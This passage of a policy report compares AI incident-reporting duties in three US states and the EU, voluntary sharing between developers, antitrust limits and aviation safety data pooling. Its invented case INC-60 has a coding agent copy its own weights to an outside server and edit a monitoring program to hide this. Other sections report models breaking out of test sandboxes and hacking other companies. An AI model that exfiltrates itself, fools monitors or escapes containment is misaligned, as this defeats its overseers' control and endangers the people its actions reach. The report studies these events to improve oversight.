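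This narrow retention duty covers the full text of a safety framework but not the logs of an agent that violated it. None of the three reporting sections requires a developer to keep trajectories, network logs or the reasons for a decision after an incident. The EU code's five-year rule for incident documentation covers some of these records for companies that have signed it.

### One incident with six recipients

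In INC-60, another invented incident, a developer sells a model in Europe and the United States, and its own engineers use it as a coding agent. On the night of 5 April 2027, the agent copies the model's weights to a rented server outside the company. It also edits a monitoring program so that its activity looks normal.

An engineer discovers both actions at 10 a.m. on 6 April. Nobody has been hurt, but the company accepts that the model's ability to hide from its monitors and copy itself shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The incident is therefore reportable in all three states. It also falls under the EU's five-day rule for serious cybersecurity breaches, which covers the escape of model weights.

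| Due | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April, 10 a.m. | New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| 9 April, 10 a.m. | Illinois Emergency Management Agency | 72 hours |
| 9 April, 10 a.m. | Illinois Attorney General | 72 hours |
| 11 April | EU AI Office | 5 days |
| 14 April | Investors, if the company is listed and judges the breach material on 8 April | 4 business days |
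| 21 April | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |

The company might argue for later dates in two states. New York's 72 hours run from a determination that an incident has occurred or from when the developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief that one has, and the statute does not specify which governs when the two differ. If a company committee made its formal determination at 10 a.m. on 12 April, its lawyers might claim that the report was due on 15 April. California's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, which SB 53 does not define, so the company might count from the same determination and put that deadline at 27 April. Illinois's law refers only to the reasonable belief, which makes its deadline harder to postpone.

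The company's own records contain much more than the reports require. In January, its testers saw the model disable a monitor in 2 of 500 runs and filed the result as T-310. The head of research approved internal use anyway in decision DEC-40, reasoning that a second monitor would catch any attempt to remove the weights. The second monitor stopped one such attempt in February. On 15 April 2027, the hosting company's logs showed that a stranger had downloaded the weights from the rented server.

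The table shows which of these facts the developer would have to report to each authority under the incident rules. "No" means the developer need not report the fact, although it could volunteer the information or an official could ask for it.

| Fact | California | New York | Illinois | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the incident | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent was in internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the form | No, unless it helps explain the events |
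| Model version | No | No | No | Yes |
| The download discovered on 15 April | Probably, because the report is due later | Only in an optional amendment | Only in an optional amendment | In an update due by 9 May |
| The attempt blocked in February | No | No | No | In the final report |
| A full analysis of how the monitoring failed | No | No | No | In the final report |
| The January test result | No | No | No | Only if the root cause analysis uses it |
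| Who approved DEC-40, and why | No | No | No | No |

California has the longest deadline but might receive the most complete of the three state reports. New York and Illinois would know about the escape within three days, but they might never learn that someone had downloaded the weights, because under their laws a developer "may" amend its report but doesn't have to. If the company sent California the same text on 9 April, no state would be certain to learn about the download. A short deadline works better with compulsory updates, as in the EU code, because otherwise states have to choose between an early report and a complete one.

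The emergency rule would also apply if the stranger threatened to use the downloaded model in an attack that put lives at imminent risk. The company would then have 24 hours from discovering the risk to tell the police or another suitable authority.

The notice to investors is the only one of the six that the public could read straight away. The company would have to file it only if it treated the escape as a cybersecurity incident. Even then, it would not have to notify investors if it decided that the escape was dangerous to the public but immaterial to its finances.

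An employee could supply some of the missing facts. California protects staff responsible for assessing or managing these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the Attorney General or a federal authority. A tester who thought the company had ignored T-310 could therefore report that. The state would then have a second account of the same event, but officials would have to match it with the company's report themselves because the law does not require a shared reference number.

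### Who may read California's reports

California exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and protected employees' reports from public records requests, according to the text of its reporting section on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. The Office of Emergency Services must also restrict information about internal use to staff with a specific need to know. It must review every incident report from a developer, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public.

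The office or the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. CalMatters (2025) notes that even legislators may receive redacted versions. The provision does not list other states, foreign regulators or the organisations affected by an incident as recipients, and it does not cover the internal-use summaries.

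New York's office has more freedom to share what it receives. It may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", and the incident reports remain exempt from public disclosure after sharing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) stresses that sharing is at the office's discretion. New York could apparently send its report on INC-60 to California, but it is less clear that California could send its own to New York, because "appropriate state agencies" most naturally means agencies in California. The two offices may therefore be unable to compare their reports directly, even though the same company wrote both.

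Reports can also reach the officials who enforce the law. Illinois's Attorney General receives them directly and, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026), is the only official who can enforce the act. New York's office must consider sending reports to the state's Attorney General, who can sue for the fines. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents.

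None of the three reporting sections includes a safe harbour. A company's lawyers have good reason to keep the "short and plain statement" very short, since a frank account of DEC-40 could become evidence against the company. All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which limits what the lawyers can leave out. But the law still allows an accurate report that contains little that would help another developer avoid the same mistake.

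The public will have to rely mainly on the annual reports. California's first is due in January 2027 and will contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents the office has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It does not have to discuss the Hugging Face attack. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may also have trouble giving useful detail about an incident without revealing whose model was involved.

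Readers will not be able to get a reliable count of incidents by adding the three states' annual totals, because a single event such as INC-60 could appear in all three. After the states have removed the names, nobody outside government could tell that the three entries described the same event. Officials could find the duplicates before publishing if the confidential files carried a shared incident number and the states had authority to exchange those numbers.

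### The White House demand

The federal government has instead set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force has 120 days to submit its recommendations, which puts the deadline at 1 February 2027.

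In October, after the visa applications case, the task force demanded immediate disclosure and called reporting and fixing such incidents a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Axios story through Anadolu Agency, found no explanation of how the government would monitor compliance or what penalties it might impose.

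Clayton's remarks suggest that the rules are unfinished. On 17 October he called a timely and comprehensive reporting process a central priority and said companies and agencies could use it to identify harms and coordinate their response. He cited the visa case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. For now, developers have a strongly worded demand from the White House but no published equivalent of the states' four fields and deadlines. The practices that NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA issued in October are voluntary and mostly concern preparation and evidence.

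By November, officials were also offering incentives. At a White House meeting, task force members urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report, cites an unnamed official who said that older enforcement standards might discourage companies from sharing important information. Emil Michael, a senior defence official and the task force's deputy head, described his work with AI companies on reporting protocols.

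This resembles a temporary safe harbour, but it is only a recommendation to agencies. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, a member of the task force, attended the same meeting. His agency had recently laid the groundwork for legal action against AI companies over product safety. A promise of restraint from federal agencies would not by itself stop states from enforcing their own laws, so a developer's lawyers would still have to consider whether a candid federal report could reach a state attorney general.

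Congress has not passed an equivalent of the state laws. When Pritzker signed the Illinois act, he blamed this on legislators' ties to interests that profit from an unregulated industry, according to Springfield Business Journal.

### Replacing state reports with a federal one

Even without a new act of Congress, a suitable federal rule could replace some of the state reports. SB 53 sets out how this would work in California:

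1. The Office of Emergency Services adopts a regulation that names a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter, and it must aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
2. A developer tells the office that it intends to comply by following that federal standard.
3. As long as the developer meets the standard, California treats it as having met the state's reporting requirements.
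4. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it breaks California law.
5. If the federal standard is no longer equivalent, the office must withdraw the regulation.

The words "guidance document" could make this route unusually flexible. If federal officials published voluntary reporting guidance with strong enough standards, California could designate it, and any developer that opted in would then have to follow it under state law. The October practices are probably not suitable, because they call for whatever reports the law requires instead of setting an equivalent reporting standard. The White House demand for "immediate" disclosure sounds stricter than 15 days, but a statement to the press is not enough for California to compare the two.

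California can accept a federal standard that does not require reports to the state, so the office might never receive a record of an incident involving a company based there. The incident might also be missing from the annual report, which covers only incidents the office has reviewed. New York has a similar clause, but a developer that uses it must send the state a copy of each federal incident report at the same time as the original.

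Illinois demands more of the federal standard, which must also require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting, with rules at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. Such a standard, if it existed, could substitute for the whole Illinois act, including the safety framework duty. The law tells the agency to designate one or more federal standards, so the agency could be required to designate one that does not yet exist.

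INC-60 has six recipients, and a mandatory federal report would add a seventh. If the federal government adopted a reporting standard without audits, only California's office could be removed. If the standard included audits that satisfied Illinois, the state's two authorities could be removed too. That would leave four recipients: the federal authority, New York with its copy, the EU AI Office and investors. A federal standard could therefore reduce duplication considerably, but more than one report would still be needed.

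The copy to New York would at least help officials match their files, because both governments would hold the same text. The states could get some of that benefit now by accepting a common form, since their required fields are nearly identical. The form could include the developer's incident number and the model version. Each state could keep its own deadline and confidentiality rules.

### Should states keep adding rules?

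*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and others, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, gives the most favourable reading of California's experiment. It argues that regulating too early may entrench ineffective rules, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm, and that SB 53 lets governments learn more before choosing. Under the law, companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and public bodies check the claims. Other states, and eventually the federal government, can then use what California learns.

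Ziosi and her co-authors do not think the law is sufficient. They want California to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also think it is important to decide early how to sort incoming incident reports, since the first procedures may shape the system for years. One member of the writing group now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, and another works at Anthropic, which has to file them.

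Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* also approves of SB 53, but for its restraint. The free-market think tank prefers disclosure and incident reports to technical requirements or pre-release approval because reporting leaves companies room to experiment and lets lawmakers respond to demonstrated rather than hypothetical risks. By this reasoning, each extra state requirement weakens the law's main advantage.

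The argument for narrow rules depends on reports revealing the demonstrated risks, and California's rules missed the Hugging Face attack. Someone who wants policy to follow evidence therefore has a good reason to support a lower reporting threshold, even if they oppose requiring approval before release. Companies would have more incidents to report, but the change wouldn't restrict how they build their models.

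California may extend its requirements much further. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", and the recommendations arrived on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists wider incident reporting, mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout development, emergency shutdowns and limits on AI that designs its own successors. CalMatters reports that the proposals would also cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

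With a 48-hour deadline, California's report on INC-60 would be due at 10 a.m. on 8 April, making the state the first recipient on the list instead of the last. California would learn of the escape sooner, but it probably wouldn't learn of the download discovered a week later unless the new law also required updates. The change could also make a single federal report harder to achieve. A federal standard with a 72-hour deadline is stricter than California's current rule, but the state might no longer accept it as equivalent if its own deadline were 48 hours.

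## The Frontier Model Forum: safety information shared between competing developers

No authority in the EU, California, New York or Illinois has a duty to pass one developer's incident report to its competitors. The main arrangement for sharing between developers is a private, voluntary agreement to exchange certain kinds of safety information, which every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), by the Forum's director, lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list does not include xAI or any Chinese developer.

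### The 2025 agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three kinds of information that members may share:

- vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) and poisoned training data
- threats, meaning attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it without permission, including who is behind them and how they work
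- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously

Incidents are not a separate category, so a member can share one only as far as it fits one of these three. The invented INC-52 would fit awkwardly. The agent kept looking for a way out, which might count as evidence of autonomy, but the incident was caused by an engineer's change to a list of permitted websites, not by a flaw in the model. Other developers would probably learn more from the engineer's mistake than from the agent's behavior.

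The Forum has described only in outline how members share information. A member decides to share an item and sends it through the Forum's secure system to the teams at other companies that work on the relevant risk. Recipients may use it only for nine listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, designing evaluations and preparing incident response plans. In an early trial, the Forum alerted researchers at other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on malicious users.

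A 2025 online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement isn't public. Outsiders therefore can't tell how anyone would enforce it. The announcements listed on the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page don't mention a deadline for sharing, a retention period or reference numbers for individual items. If items have no reference numbers, a recipient that fixes a flaw can't easily link its fix to the sender's record of the flaw.

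Little is known about how much members share. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said they had also used the agreement to write guidance on requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gives no count of items shared and no example of a flaw that one member fixed because another reported it. The best-documented use of the agreement is still the April 2026 exchange about distillation. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI confirmed its part in that exchange, and Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

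### Sharing is not reporting

The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is continuous and usually voluntary, and it runs in several directions so that everyone can learn. Incident reporting follows a particular event and runs one way, from a company to an authority, usually because a law requires it. Incident response means containing an event and recovering from it.

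The Forum wants companies to share near misses mainly through voluntary channels. It argues that a broad duty to report them would overwhelm officials with minor cases and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. GovAI instead recommends making near-miss reporting mandatory. The volume of cases partly supports the Forum's argument. By September, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of model misbehaviour, including failed attempts. No state office could read that many reports properly. But the Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports, and under a voluntary system each company decides which of its failures its rivals hear about. A mandatory rule with a severity threshold would deal with most of the volume.

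The Forum also warns against designing a sharing scheme that triggers reporting duties, which could happen under the EU code. If a Forum member received a rival's description of an attack, searched its logs and found the same pattern, that suspicion would start the code's reporting period. A developer that never searched would have no deadline. A safe harbour for incidents that a company finds by following up a shared warning would reduce this disincentive to search.

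### Why rivals hold back

The most useful failure reports are detailed, but the details are what a company least wants a competitor to have. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal OpenAI research model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Their trajectories could show another developer how that model reasons, and perhaps something about how OpenAI trained it. A competitor could also use a large set of trajectories for distillation, which three Forum members have worked together to stop.

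Competitors could also use safety findings to win customers. For example, Anthropic has published a finding that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sealed test environment in 1.5% of certain test runs. The company stressed that the model could not complete the task in those runs without escaping. A competitor's sales staff could quote the figure and leave out the explanation. The Forum's list of permitted uses would prohibit this for information shared through the Forum, but outsiders cannot check whether members comply.

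Another danger is that a dated item in the Forum's channel would be evidence that the sender and every recipient knew about a flaw on that day. If a recipient did nothing and its own agent later caused harm through the same flaw, a plaintiff could argue that the company had been warned. A group of Republican state attorneys general has already asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face breach (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). A cautious lawyer might therefore object to receiving failure reports as well as to sending them.

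Developers may be reluctant partly because they are unsure what to share. In September an OpenAI spokesperson told ITPro (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*) that there was still no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour across training, evaluation and deployment, and that the company was working on one.

### What competition law allows

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, bars rivals from coordinating when they should be competing. The main US provision, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. It does not forbid competitors to discuss safety, but the legal risk depends on what they exchange and what they then agree to do. The table follows the distinctions in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

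| What competitors exchange | Antitrust risk in the US |
|---|---|
| Signs of an attack, model vulnerabilities, malicious uses, defensive techniques | Low, if they keep to technical information |
| Incident reports | Similar, if they leave out commercial plans |
| Model capabilities, deployment conditions, technical standards | Higher, because these can affect product design |
| Release dates, investment in training, the pace of development | High, especially if the companies agree to slow down |
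| Prices, customers, costs, output, strategic plans | High |

Of the Forum's three categories, capabilities of concern therefore comes closest to competitively sensitive information. A warning that models can now carry out a certain kind of cyberattack helps other companies prepare, but it may also reveal how far along a competitor's next product is. The limits on use presumably exist partly for this reason.

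A single audit trail makes the problem harder because, inside one company, it should link each incident to the release decision behind it. If competitors could follow that link for a model still in testing, they might learn its planned release date. A record shared between developers would have to include the incident and the failed safeguard but remove the link to the decision, or show only that a decision exists.

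Companies have some official reassurance about sharing cyber threat information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted the exchange of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures from antitrust law. Congress originally set the act to expire in September 2025 and then extended it for short periods, so a company has to confirm that the act is in force on the day it shares anything. The act also fits an outsider's attack on a model better than the model's own misbehaviour.

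The two agencies have had no general guidance on collaboration between competitors since December 2024, when they withdrew guidelines that included explicit safety zones. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, they asked for public comments on a replacement in early 2026 but had not issued one when the article appeared, after comments closed in May. One submission proposed a 25% market-share threshold for research collaborations. The Forum's six members together would probably exceed that, so such a rule would help small developers more than it would help the Forum's members.

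Officials have sent mixed signals. According to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division was asked in April about the exchange on distillation and said his team monitored such activity in the AI industry. By September his successor, Stanley Woodward, was offering to meet any frontier developer with a concern, and the department was considering new guidance. The debate was still open on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), asked contributors whether existing law was enough.

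Much of the argument is about a separate request by AI companies, which have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they can slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission responded that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use it to keep out new ones. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, thinks genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. He is probably right about incident records. Developers would do well to ask for permission to share failure reports separately from permission to delay products, because asking for both together risks having officials refuse both.

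Even favourable antitrust guidance would leave some risk, because it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. It describes what federal agencies will choose to pursue, and a court may find it persuasive. Meserole has asked for clearer guidance on antitrust, export controls, and when the public could obtain information that a company gives the government voluntarily. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act can reduce the damages that members of a registered research venture face, but it doesn't make an unlawful agreement lawful.

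In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and informal coordination that restrict competition. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are strictest about exchanges that reveal future prices or output, and even a one-way disclosure can break the rules. Article 101 exempts arrangements whose benefits reach consumers, if the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains. Companies must judge for themselves whether they qualify. Developers should be able to share a jailbreak or a faulty safeguard fairly safely, but not a release schedule. According to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, the EU's competition chief argued in September that competition itself reduces AI risk, which does not suggest much sympathy for a joint slowdown.

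### The "Responsible Reporting" proposal of 2024

A year before the Forum's agreement, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, designed a system that would have joined sharing and reporting. Developers would send information to governments, to other developers and to independent experts, at different levels of detail:

| Information | Government | Other developers | Independent experts |
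|---|---|---|---|
| Current and planned training runs, training techniques, uses of the model | Yes | No | No |
| Risk assessments, dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards and internal risk management, including where they failed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

This would have kept the most commercially sensitive material away from competitors. Kolt and colleagues admit that the boundary is blurred, since a new alignment technique can be both a safeguard and a product improvement. They also propose a reciprocity rule, under which only developers that contribute information receive any. That deals with free riders, but a small developer with nothing to report, or a reckless one that refuses to take part, would miss warnings it needed.

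Governments and companies have since adopted pieces of the proposal without connecting them. The paper drew on President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to give the federal government red-team results, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU and three US states now require some incident reports. Many developers also brief the US government voluntarily, including through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Developers share information with each other through the Forum, but it covers only members and has announced no rule that they must contribute to receive information. Independent experts have no regular channel. They see confidential records when a company invites them, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. The proposal would have sent reports of near misses to all three groups, but this information mostly stays with the developer.

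### Which channel carried the news in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face breach led Anthropic, a competitor, to search its own logs of old hacking tests. Anthropic found three break-ins, all of which began in test environments run by Irregular, an outside testing company.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach publicly. |
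| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing 141,006 test runs and stops all its hacking tests. |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents. |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations, one of which it can't reach. |
| Late July | Irregular tells the other developers concerned. |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings and urges other developers to search their own records. |
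| 5 August | Meta discloses that its model also broke into another company's system during Irregular's tests. |
| 18 September | Google confirms three break-ins by its Gemini model, after a press report. |

Anthropic's discovery came three days after OpenAI's announcement. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, and without the announcement they might have learned of them much later.

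Anthropic learned the news from OpenAI's public report, which it credits without mentioning the Forum. The news then probably spread through the vendor Irregular. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular later confirmed that the breaches disclosed by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were part of the same issue. OpenAI's part in this issue was separate from the Hugging Face attack. All four companies belong to the Forum. Its channel is confidential, so they may have exchanged warnings there, but nothing they published at the time credits it.

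The public still had to piece the story together over seven weeks. Google learned of its model's break-ins at the end of July and decided they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Its security vice-president said Google had made sure the three affected companies knew, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*. In the meantime, a reader could easily have mistaken one vendor's misconfigured test environment for several unrelated losses of control. A shared incident number would have prevented that mistake, even if each company had kept its own report.

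If OpenAI had privately told the other Forum members about the alert of 27 June on the same day, before the public warning, Anthropic could have started its search 26 days sooner. The agreement would probably have allowed this, since autonomy is one of its capabilities of concern, but nothing obliged OpenAI to do it. An earlier search would have meant earlier warnings to victims, but it would not have prevented the break-ins, because Anthropic's earliest known cases dated from April or before and Google's from May. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open internet connection until July, so they had nothing to share in the spring.

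A quick search can also miss incidents. Anthropic used AI agents to speed up its review of the transcripts, and the agents overlooked a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across the missing transcripts in August while preparing files for METR. Deployment records that named the testing vendor would have helped, because Irregular could then have sent all its customers one short description of the fault to check against those records.

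The largest developers have since begun working together more closely outside the Forum's original agreement. OpenAI said in September that it had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The three companies plan to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body could agree on a common format for failure reports, which the Forum has not published. But with only three founders, it might begin with fewer members than the Forum and leave out developers such as Meta, which Irregular's faulty test environment also affected.

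## Airline safety data: competitors' records pooled under a neutral custodian

US airlines compete with each other, but since 2007 they have pooled flight data and staff reports in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the airlines, launched it with the industry. A third party, the non-profit MITRE Corporation, holds and analyses the airlines' data. MITRE runs research centres for the US government.

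By 2007, a joint government and industry team had reported that the fatal accident rate had fallen 83% over ten years, which left fewer crashes to learn from. McCollum explains in the MITRE article *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* that the partners then needed large amounts of data to find hazards before they caused an accident.

### How a record passes through ASIAS

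ASIAS's *About* pages describe most of the route that an airline's records take:

1. The airline sends digital data recorded during its flights, and reports in which pilots and other staff describe problems. The FAA and public sources supply air traffic controllers' reports, radar tracks and weather data.
2. MITRE takes in the airline's records. The airline still owns them, and no other member can open them directly.
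3. Analysts join records of the same flight, such as a pilot's report, the flight recorder data and the radar track.
4. They remove identifying details, such as names in staff reports.
5. A board of government and industry representatives authorises studies, according to an older page from ASIAS, and analysts query the data over a secure network.
6. Members receive the findings, along with benchmarks that let an airline compare itself with an anonymous industry average.

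The ban on opening another member's data also applies to the FAA, so the regulator can see studies and averages but not an individual airline's files. HSToday reported that a 2021 audit found the FAA did not give its own safety inspectors access to national trends that could have improved their oversight.

Members did not agree to join records by flight until 2015, eight years after the launch, according to the history in ASIAS's *About* pages. In 2021, the joined records made possible a study of faults in the radio signals that guide aircraft to the runway. Analysts can follow a pilot's report to the radar track of the same flight, much as they would in a single audit trail, but the link to the airline is deliberately withheld from readers of the finished study.

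### Protection for companies and individuals

Airlines that volunteer evidence of their own mistakes have some legal protection. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), a federal rule, bars the agency from using flight data from an approved programme to take enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except over criminal or deliberate acts. A federal statute also limits disclosure of voluntary safety reports, flight data and ASIAS studies. According to FAA slides, the statute protects these records from public records requests unless the information is de-identified or another law requires the airline to provide it.

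These protections are weaker in court. The Flight Safety Foundation, an industry non-profit, has complained that prosecutors and judges do not protect the confidentiality of volunteered safety information, and has asked legislators to intervene. An airline that fears lawsuits more than fines therefore has less reason to trust the arrangement.

Individuals have their own channel, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the FAA. According to Wei and Heim, people came to trust the system partly because NASA does not regulate airlines. ASRS has received more than 2 million reports since 1975. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* bars the FAA from using these reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. ASIAS data includes ASRS reports.

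A similar channel for staff at AI developers could fill gaps in company files. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, a confidential report could have described what the on-call staff saw on 27 June and whether anyone pressed them to keep the evaluation running.

### Participation and results

Seven airlines signed up in 2007, although a MITRE manager quoted by McCollum says four initially agreed to share data. ASIAS now lists 45 commercial air carriers, as well as manufacturers, universities and operators of smaller aircraft. McCollum, writing when ASIAS had 46 airlines, reports that they covered more than 99% of US airline operations.

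ASIAS can query millions of flight records. It reports well over 150 completed studies, which have led to 24 voluntary safety measures and three FAA safety alerts. That is about one measure for every six studies, but some studies check whether existing measures work and need not produce new ones.

The best-documented change concerns two parallel runways at Denver. After a runway project in 2004, airliners approaching them began to receive many alerts from their collision-avoidance systems, according to the FAA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) Alerts at Denver* (2022). The strongest alert, a resolution advisory, tells pilots to climb or descend at once. In 2010 the joint safety team recommended changes to reduce these alerts. In 2019 controllers began separating the approaching aircraft vertically by 1,000 feet, but this mostly moved the alerts to a later part of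 the approach.

The FAA worried that pilots were getting used to the alerts. On about 17% of approaches, while the aircraft were still converging, crews had set the system to warn of nearby traffic but give no instructions. False alarms were therefore weakening a defence against real collisions.

ASIAS then helped an FAA and industry team assess the risk. As a result, on 30 November 2023 the FAA introduced a new approach to one runway, angled 3 degrees away from the other. Aireon's *Tracking Mitigation Efficacy* counted 466 resolution advisories in the 60 days before the change and 18 in the 60 days after it, a fall of 96%. The rate has since stayed at about 20 every 60 days.

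Aireon sells the aircraft-tracking service that produced these figures, but the fall is large and has lasted, so the new approach probably caused most of it. The fall in collision risk is harder to judge because many of the alerts came from a system that was not designed for these approaches. How much pooled data contributed is also uncertain. ASIAS describes its analysis as leading directly to the change, while FAA's *Planned Implementation of 3° Lateral Offset Approaches Serving Runway 16R at Denver* mentions only "recent studies". The solution came 13 years after the joint team's recommendation.

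### The warnings before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. It was the deadliest US air accident since November 2001, according to *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates such accidents.

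Federal data had contained signs of the danger for years. KBIA (2025) reported that the NTSB counted 15,214 close encounters between airliners and helicopters from October 2021 to December 2024. The airport had 944,179 commercial operations in that period, so there was one encounter for every 62 operations. In 85 cases the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

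Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, gave Congress the board's full analysis, which traces several sets of records and what people did with them. (The 85 pilots' reports in the table are a separate count from the 85 closest encounters.)

| Record | What it contained | What people did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters detected automatically by an FAA system called ARIA | About 390 a month within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | ASIAS had access but did not actively monitor them |
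| ARIA's reports of possible safety risks, June 2022 to May 2025 | 874 reports for the area | FAA reviewers classed none as a near midair collision |
| FAA radar-based data, January 2018 to February 2025 | 348 encounters within 500 feet on two helicopter routes | The FAA had not used them to track close encounters before the accident |
| Airline pilots' reports, February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls with helicopters | PSA, the airline flying the jet, reviewed its own pilots' reports but did not identify a heightened risk |
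| Tower controllers' proposals, prompted by a near collision in 2013 | Move or remove the helicopter route | FAA management did not adopt them |

Limited access explains part of the failure. PSA belonged to ASIAS but could not see the radar or ARIA data. The Army did not take part in ASIAS and had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data. Most helicopter operators did not know that they had set off alerts in airliners, and one that found out changed its procedures.

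But the FAA had access to most of the sources, and investigators concluded that it had missed several chances to identify the risk. Its reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, rather than how close the aircraft had come to colliding. They did not normally search the voluntary reports, and they had no standard measure of "too close". In February 2024 an FAA vice president praised ARIA, saying that using data on less serious events "proactively prevents accidents", according to Business Wire. Homendy told reporters after the collision that the FAA could have used the data at any time, FlightGlobal reported.

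The controllers' experience is the strongest evidence against expecting too much from a consolidated record. They had identified the dangerous location and proposed a remedy without a larger database. Better data might have strengthened their case, but someone with the power to move the route still had to move it.

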